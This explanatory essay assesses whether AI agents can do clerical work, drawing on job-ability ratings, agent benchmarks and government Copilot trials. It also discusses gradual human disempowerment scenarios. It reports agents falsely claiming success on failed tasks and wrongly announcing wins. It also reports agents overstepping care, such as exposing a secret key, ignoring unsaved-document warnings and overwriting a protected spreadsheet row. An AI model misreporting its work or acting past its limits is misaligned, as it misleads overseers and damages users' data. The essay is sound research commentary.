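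On this view, the important questions about the rent grant are who decided that all money received counts as income, and who gains or loses as a result. An AI can apply that definition quickly, but it can't calculate the right balance between helping tenants fast and preventing fraud. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who says "you can't optimize a trade-off". The two goals have no common unit, so someone has to choose how much weight to give each.

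But a model can apply a trade-off that nobody chose. Suppose its refusals stop 50 fraudulent claims but also turn away 200 honest tenants. That trade-off has the effects of a political choice, and the tenants may find it as hard to challenge as the farmers found the grain grades.

Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will give leaders the obedient bureaucracy that some of its supporters promise. Senior Chinese officials already use statistics such as economic growth to judge provincial officials, who respond by manipulating the numbers. If leaders relied on reports written by language models instead, the provincial officials could try to influence the documents the models read. Harari partly agrees. He told Noema that a dictatorship run by AI would eventually make terrible mistakes with nothing to correct them, and that dictators should fear an AI subordinate they can't control.

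Both accounts allow AI to have large effects without being generally intelligent, but they differ over who would hold the power. A system that approves loans may act as an agent while a bank's managers still use it to exercise power over borrowers. One way to tell whether the managers still hold that power is to see if they can change the system when they want different decisions. If they can't, or no longer know what to change, Harari's description fits better.

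### From "not general" to "no large effects"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without AI seizing power. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the process would affect the economy, culture and politics. AI would replace workers and decision-makers, and AI-generated content would change how ideas develop and spread. The state could become efficient but leave citizens no real part in governing.

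The political part of the argument depends on incentives. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, which they would need less if AI produced most of the wealth. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that depend mainly on oil revenue, where governments have less reason to look after their people. The comparison has limits, because Norway also earns a great deal from oil but was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. Existing institutions can therefore make a difference.

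Each step in such a process might look small. If the city let AI take over a fifth of the remaining human decisions every year, after ten years people would make only about 11% of the decisions they made at the start (0.8^10). The change could start before any AI worked alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive, they could displace the workers even if their work reflects human values less well.

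Harari's argument describes what could happen, not a measured trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. In its summary of the scenario, AI also becomes more capable than human experts across many connected domains. The scenario therefore shows how people could lose control without a sudden takeover, but it doesn't show that a narrow system could cause this. Many specialised systems together might have the same effect if they covered enough kinds of work.

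Losing a task to AI is also different from losing control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If AI decides every rent grant in a city, people there are not permanently disempowered by that definition as long as voters can still change the rules and tenants can appeal to a person with the time and authority to overrule the system.

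Great strength in one domain could have large effects much faster. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model that its developer judges extremely dangerous at hacking can therefore still be unreliable at simple physical reasoning, as Astra was on DominoBench.

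The rating doesn't show that a narrow system could do the same, because hacking draws on programming, planning and reading, and Astra is good at many other things. The rating also describes Astra's abilities rather than any damage it has done. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. But hacking weakens the objection that AI has only the authority institutions grant it. The city has to accept an official's decision before it pays a grant, whereas an intruder in the payment system can send the money without anyone's approval.

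## Office work: what it demands and how well AI agents do it

Whether a city could let an AI handle its rent grants depends partly on whether the AI can do the work. To judge that, we need to know what the work demands. A list of the AI's weaknesses is not enough on its own, and neither is Harari's point about power through documents.

The usual argument in favour can be put precisely. Suppose a job uses a certain set of abilities. For each ability i in that set, let r_i be the lowest level at which a worker can do the job acceptably, and let a_i be the level the system has reached. The system can do the job if

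a_i ≥ r_i for every ability i that the job uses

A system could meet the condition while scoring zero on every ability the job doesn't require. But among the abilities the job does require, strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a clerk who writes beautifully but misreads dates will still pay invoices late.

The required level has to include reliability. Even a clerk who gets 95% of payments right sends five wrong ones a day if she handles 100. The worker also has to use the abilities together. A system might do well on separate tests of applying rules and doing sums, yet lose track of the rule while doing the sum. With these additions, the condition is hard to dispute, and the remaining disagreement is about which abilities a job uses and at what level.

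### A secretary and an electrician

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database rates how important dozens of abilities are in each occupation, from 0 to 100. The table compares some of its ratings for *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive* with those for electricians.

| Ability | Secretaries and assistants | Electricians |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding written text | 75 | 60 |
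| Writing clearly | 75 | 50 |
| Understanding speech | 75 | 69 |
| Seeing detail at close range | 72 | 75 |
| Putting things in order by a rule | 66 | 69 |
| Visualisation (picturing how things look once they move) | 28 | 60 |
| Memorisation | 28 | 47 |
| Finger dexterity | 28 | 69 |
| Depth perception | 0 | 50 |
| Spatial orientation (knowing where you are and where other things are) | 0 | 28 |

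Secretaries mostly need to understand and produce language, which is what language models do best. The abilities that critics say the models lack, such as visualisation and spatial orientation, get low ratings for secretaries. A model without these abilities might therefore still be a good secretary, though it would be a poor electrician.

A simpler reason software can't do an electrician's work is that little of it can be done on a computer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that fewer than 0.5% of American electricians could routinely telework in 2025. Secretaries can do much more of their work on a computer, such as keeping databases, scheduling appointments and completing forms.

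But secretaries do other work too. O*NET puts answering the telephone and greeting visitors at the top of their task list, and 79% of the secretaries in its survey have face-to-face discussions every day. They also open the post, run the copier and hand out supplies, which a model could be unable to do even if it had every ability in the first five rows.

### What the ratings leave out

The ratings in the table show only how important each requirement is to a job, but the condition above depends on the level the job needs. Close vision is important in both jobs, for example, but neither needs sharper eyes than most people have. O*NET rates importance and level separately. In its *work activities*, executive secretaries get 4.50 out of 5 for the importance of getting information, and 4.33 on a separate scale for the level.

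The ratings also describe jobs that people do, so they say little about what every person can be assumed to have. Electricians get only 28 for spatial orientation, but an electrician who had no idea where the fuse box was in relation to the stairs couldn't work at all. Secretaries get 0, yet they walk to the right filing cabinet many times a day. A rating of 0 can mean that the job doesn't use an ability, or that it uses no more of it than everybody has. An employer hiring people can ignore the difference. An employer considering a machine can't, because the machine may lack what everybody has. (The ten-ability scorecard has a similar blind spot, since factor analysis can't find an ability on which people don't differ.)

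Sometimes the ratings instead overstate what a job requires. Close vision gets 72 for secretaries, but blind people do secretarial work with software that reads the screen aloud. The rating reflects how people usually do the job. A language model can likewise receive an email as text without processing a picture of the screen. The abilities a job requires therefore depend partly on the tools and on how willing the employer is to change the way the work is done.

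### Sight, time and memory at a desk

Many office programs can still be used only by looking at a screen and clicking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests how well agents can use such programs by working from screenshots. It has 108 tasks on a simulated desktop with 31 working websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. A skilled person would need about 1.6 hours for the median task.

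One task is to submit an expense claim, with complications that would be familiar to an experienced secretary. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, copy amounts from messy receipts, check them against bank charges, and find the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask.

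Working on a screen requires sight, and it can also require quick reactions. On a travel site, an advertisement drifts across the page while the agent is trying to make a booking. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. O*NET gives secretaries a 0 for reaction time, and a person would close the advertisement without noticing that it took any ability.

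According to O*NET, 41% of secretaries face deadlines every day. An agent can always look up the time, but it has more trouble noticing that the situation has changed. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was busy with another request, and a later correction changed the budget and the approved suppliers. Agents tended to continue with their existing plans.

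Memorisation scores only 28 for secretaries, presumably because they can write things down. But they still remember that they made a note and roughly what it was about. On the expense claim, agents lost exact amounts and attachment details they had found earlier in the same task. Retaining a colleague's instructions between sessions is another problem, because the model's weights don't change.

Agents can avoid some of this by bypassing the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct access to data, and relatively little on clicking. This approach is often quicker, but in the purchasing task GPT-5.5 edited the file behind a spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed one of the approvals.

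### When the easy step is the obstacle

People tend to assume that someone who can do the hard part of a task can also do the easy parts. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) tested this assumption with the word game Wordle. The player guesses a five-letter word, and the colour of each tile shows whether the letter is right, misplaced or absent. Choosing good guesses is hard, while reading the colours and deleting a rejected word are so easy that most players would not count them as part of the game.

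An early version of Claude that could control a computer played an online word puzzle on 63 days and solved it 17 times. It found the website, dismissed the privacy notices and recovered from clicks that missed. But it misread colours, and when the game rejected a word, it often typed the next one without deleting the rejected one. On 42 of the 63 days, it wrongly announced that it had won.

OpenAI's o1 model gives a cleaner comparison. When the researchers described the colours to it correctly, it played about as well as a skilled person. When they gave it screenshots instead, it misread fewer than 2% of the letters but failed on 13 of the 63 days. A small error rate is enough to cause this, because a game that takes four guesses requires the model to read 20 colours. With a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is 18% (1 − 0.99^20). LeCun uses the same arithmetic in his argument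 about accumulating errors. The model could have recovered by looking again, but it usually continued as if its misreading were correct, and in seven games it reported that the feedback was wrong.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their trouble with coloured tiles is no guide to current ones. The broader finding has held up better. *OSWorld 2.0* tested much newer agents and reports that their failures came from dropping a stated requirement, guessing when they should have asked, or not checking the result, and rarely from trouble with clicking or programming. Each agent whose behaviour the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

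If the easy steps are the obstacle, an employer can learn little from a model's olympiad medals about whether it can process expense claims. Its failures on picture puzzles may not be much help either, unless the claims involve similar pictures.

### Documents and whole projects

Two tests from October 2025 gave wildly different impressions of how much paid work AI could do.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI study of 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI chose well-paid occupations whose work is mostly digital. A typical task comes with reference files, requires a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the models and a professional. They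 judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, most of them bought from people who had done the work for clients. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on about six projects (2.5%).

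The ability-requirement argument predicts a gap like this. The freelance projects include game development, product design, architecture and video, which depend heavily on visual and spatial skill, much more than office documents do. But the projects were also longer, averaging 28.9 hours, and often involved unusual file formats, so a lack of visual skill can't explain the whole gap.

Some visual weakness showed up in the office documents too. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. When the researchers prompted it to turn its documents into images and look at them before finishing, the squares disappeared, and the experts preferred its work about five percentage points more often. GPT-5 could see well enough to catch the problem, but before the new prompt it had inspected its work this way only 15% of the time.

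Both tests leave out much of office work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models everything they needed in the prompt, and they excluded tasks that involved talking to other people or relied heavily on unwritten knowledge. When they supplied less context, the models did worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with the client. In O*NET's survey, 87% of secretaries said they were in constant contact with others. A high score on either test would therefore not show whether a model could find out what a boss wants.

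Both results are also a year old, so they are better evidence of how much the answer depends on the kind of work than of what today's models can do.

### Finishing the job

When *OSWorld 2.0* launched in June 2026, the best score was 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Three months later, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much agents improved.

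The 20.6% in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) is binary accuracy, which counts a task only if every part of it is right. Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, which gives an agent credit for each checkpoint it passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task on average. Opus 4.8's comparable score is 54.8%, so Astra's is still a large improvement in three months. Business Standard reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

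How many tasks Astra finished completely doesn't follow from its partial score, but a rough calculation gives some idea. Let c be the share of tasks it finished and s its average credit on the others. Then

c + (1 − c) × s = 0.726

For Opus 4.8, the same equation gives s = 0.43. If Astra also averaged 43% on the tasks it didn't finish, it finished about 52% of all tasks. If it averaged 60% on them, it finished only about 32%. Both figures are well above 20.6%, but they would leave about 48% or 68% of the tasks for someone else to complete.

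Partial credit is a sensible way to track progress, but it can overstate how reliable a system would be in an office. An expense claim with 26 of 27 details right would score 96% if they all counted equally, but the finance department might still send it back. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

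Over 40% of the test's tasks come from creative production, research and education rather than clerical work. Some require precise drawing or video editing that a secretary wouldn't have to do. So the low completion rates might reflect the visual weaknesses that critics describe, and clerical work might be much easier for agents.

Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, make that explanation less convincing. They work for Zapier, a company that sells software for connecting office applications, and their test removes the screen altogether. The agent searches for commands and sends them as text to 47 simulated applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with an event in Google Calendar. The agent has to:

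1. Find both entries.
2. Look up the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet.
3. Check the inbox for any email that overrides them.
4. Mark the losing meeting as rescheduled.
5. Post a message that names both meetings and gives their identification numbers.

A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places, with no partial credit. In April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 9.9% of the tasks, even though it didn't have to see anything, judge a distance or move a pointer. It failed because it gave up looking for records that weren't where it expected, skipped items in a list, or paraphrased text it was told to copy exactly.

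The low score is partly by design, because the researchers made tasks harder when models found them too easy. They added irrelevant records, misleading names and rules that overrode other rules. On simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Haiku model scored 97%. Small models also scored around 80% to 100% on the hard tasks when given hints about which commands to use. They could carry out the steps but couldn't reliably work them out for themselves. The test therefore measures performance on workflows that are awkward to automate, not on a typical day's work.

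Astra scored 41.4% in September, according to Business Standard. *AssetForge* (2026) notes that the test had reached version 1.0.6 by October, so the April and September scores may not be strictly comparable, but a rise from under 10% to over 40% in five months is hard to attribute to a change of version. Astra still failed most of the tasks.

Astra did better on Agents' Last Exam, scoring 59.3%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes this benchmark as more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, in which graders compare the agent's work with hidden reference answers. The benchmark covers much more than office administration, and only about a third of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

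An office could tolerate many failures if the agent reported them. In AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans found that Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of the cases where it had failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Suppose a manager gives Opus 100 of these tasks. It completes about 10 and wrongly reports success on about 65 of the other 90. If it also reports success on the ones it completed, the manager has to check all 75 reports of finished work to find the 10 that are true.

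Even then, she would miss some damage if she looked only at the finished task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, two agents went ahead where a careful assistant would have stopped to ask. One uploaded a project as instructed and exposed a secret access key that was in one of the files. The other repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents.

### Time saved and work done

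Checking takes time, which determines whether an unreliable agent is worth using. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model, reviews the result and does the work herself if it isn't good enough. If the work takes T hours, the review takes V hours, and the model's result is acceptable with probability w, then with a single try she spends on average

V + (1 − w) × T

Suppose a task takes a worker seven hours, reviewing a model's attempt takes her one hour, and she redoes the task herself whenever she rejects the result. If she can accept 47.6% of the results, she spends about 4.7 hours per task on average, a third less than without the model. If she can accept only 2.5%, she spends about 7.8 hours, more than if she had done the work herself. The model saves time when the share of results she can accept is greater than the review time divided by the task time, which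 here is one in seven. A model can therefore be useful even if it fails on most tasks, provided that its mistakes are quick to find. But a wrong total in a spreadsheet of 3,000 rows may take longer to find than the spreadsheet took to make.

Two British government trials of Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, show how hard the savings are to measure. In the cross-government trial, about 20,000 civil servants used Copilot for three months in late 2024. They estimated it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, about 6% of a working day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation over the same period and found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive, though measuring productivity wasn't the evaluation's main aim.

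The department's evaluation also showed that users can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. Users recorded time savings on data analysis in their diaries, but when staff did a set analysis in Excel, those with Copilot were slower and less accurate than those without it. Copilot has changed a good deal since then, so the Excel result may not apply to current versions.

People can easily overestimate how much time an AI tool saves them. Someone who drafts a letter with Copilot never finds out how long it would have taken without it. She notices that the first draft appeared in seconds, but may not count the ten minutes she spent correcting it. People who volunteer for a trial may also be those who expect the tool to help.

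Even a correct estimate of time saved may not reflect a gain in productivity, which depends on what the organisation produces. Suppose Copilot saves an official ten minutes on a report but makes it longer, so that six colleagues each need three more minutes to read it. The department loses eight minutes overall. Or the official may really save 26 minutes but spend them on work that nobody measures, such as a longer conversation with a worried applicant. That could be a good use of the time, but it wouldn't appear in the number of applications she processed.

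The opposite can also happen. If Copilot helps her catch an error that would have taken up two days of a colleague's time, her own diary might record no saving.

### From tasks to jobs

A job is a set of tasks that an employer finds convenient to give to one person. Automating most of the tasks doesn't automate the job, because somebody still has to do the rest.

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take an hour, and every finished piece of work needs all ten. AI makes nine of them instant and can't help with the tenth. A piece of work that took ten hours now takes one, so each worker can produce at most ten times as much. Making the nine tasks better, cheaper or faster still can't raise that limit, because all the remaining time goes on the tenth. In general, if a share p of the work becomes instant, output per worker rises by a factor of at most

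1 / (1 − p)

This is a case of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The real gain will usually be smaller than tenfold. If someone has to spend 12 minutes checking each of the nine automated tasks, a piece of work takes 2.8 hours, and output rises by a factor of about 3.6. Output also won't rise tenfold if the tenth task is waiting for a committee that meets once a month.

The same weakness matters far more when no person is involved. If an agent can do nine of the ten tasks and nobody is there to do the tenth, the work can't be finished. So one weak but necessary step can make AI useless as a replacement for a worker even when it is a superb assistant. This also helps explain why a model can produce good documents in GDPval but fail to complete most workflows from start to finish.

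AI can eliminate jobs even if it can't do every task in them. If it lets each worker produce ten times as much and customers want only twice as much, the employer needs a fifth of the workers.

Employers can also change which tasks a job includes. If ten secretaries each spend a tenth of their time greeting visitors, an employer could replace them with one full-time receptionist and software that does the rest of their work. This is the best reply to critics who point to the physical tasks on O*NET's list, and it doesn't require the model to improve.

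But some tasks are grouped into one job because doing one helps with another. A secretary who greets a client may notice that he is upset and write him a gentler letter that afternoon. If software writes the letter, the receptionist has to realise that the client's mood is worth passing on and take the time to record it. Splitting up a job can therefore create new work, which may be harder to automate than the old.

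AI developers face a version of this problem when they divide work among specialised models. Perez-Cruz and Shin consider a system in which one model assigns each task to the right specialist, so that no single model has to be good at everything. They object that the coordinating model must be able to judge the specialists' work and its own decisions. If it can't distinguish a complete expense claim from one with a missing receipt, it will send both to the finance department.
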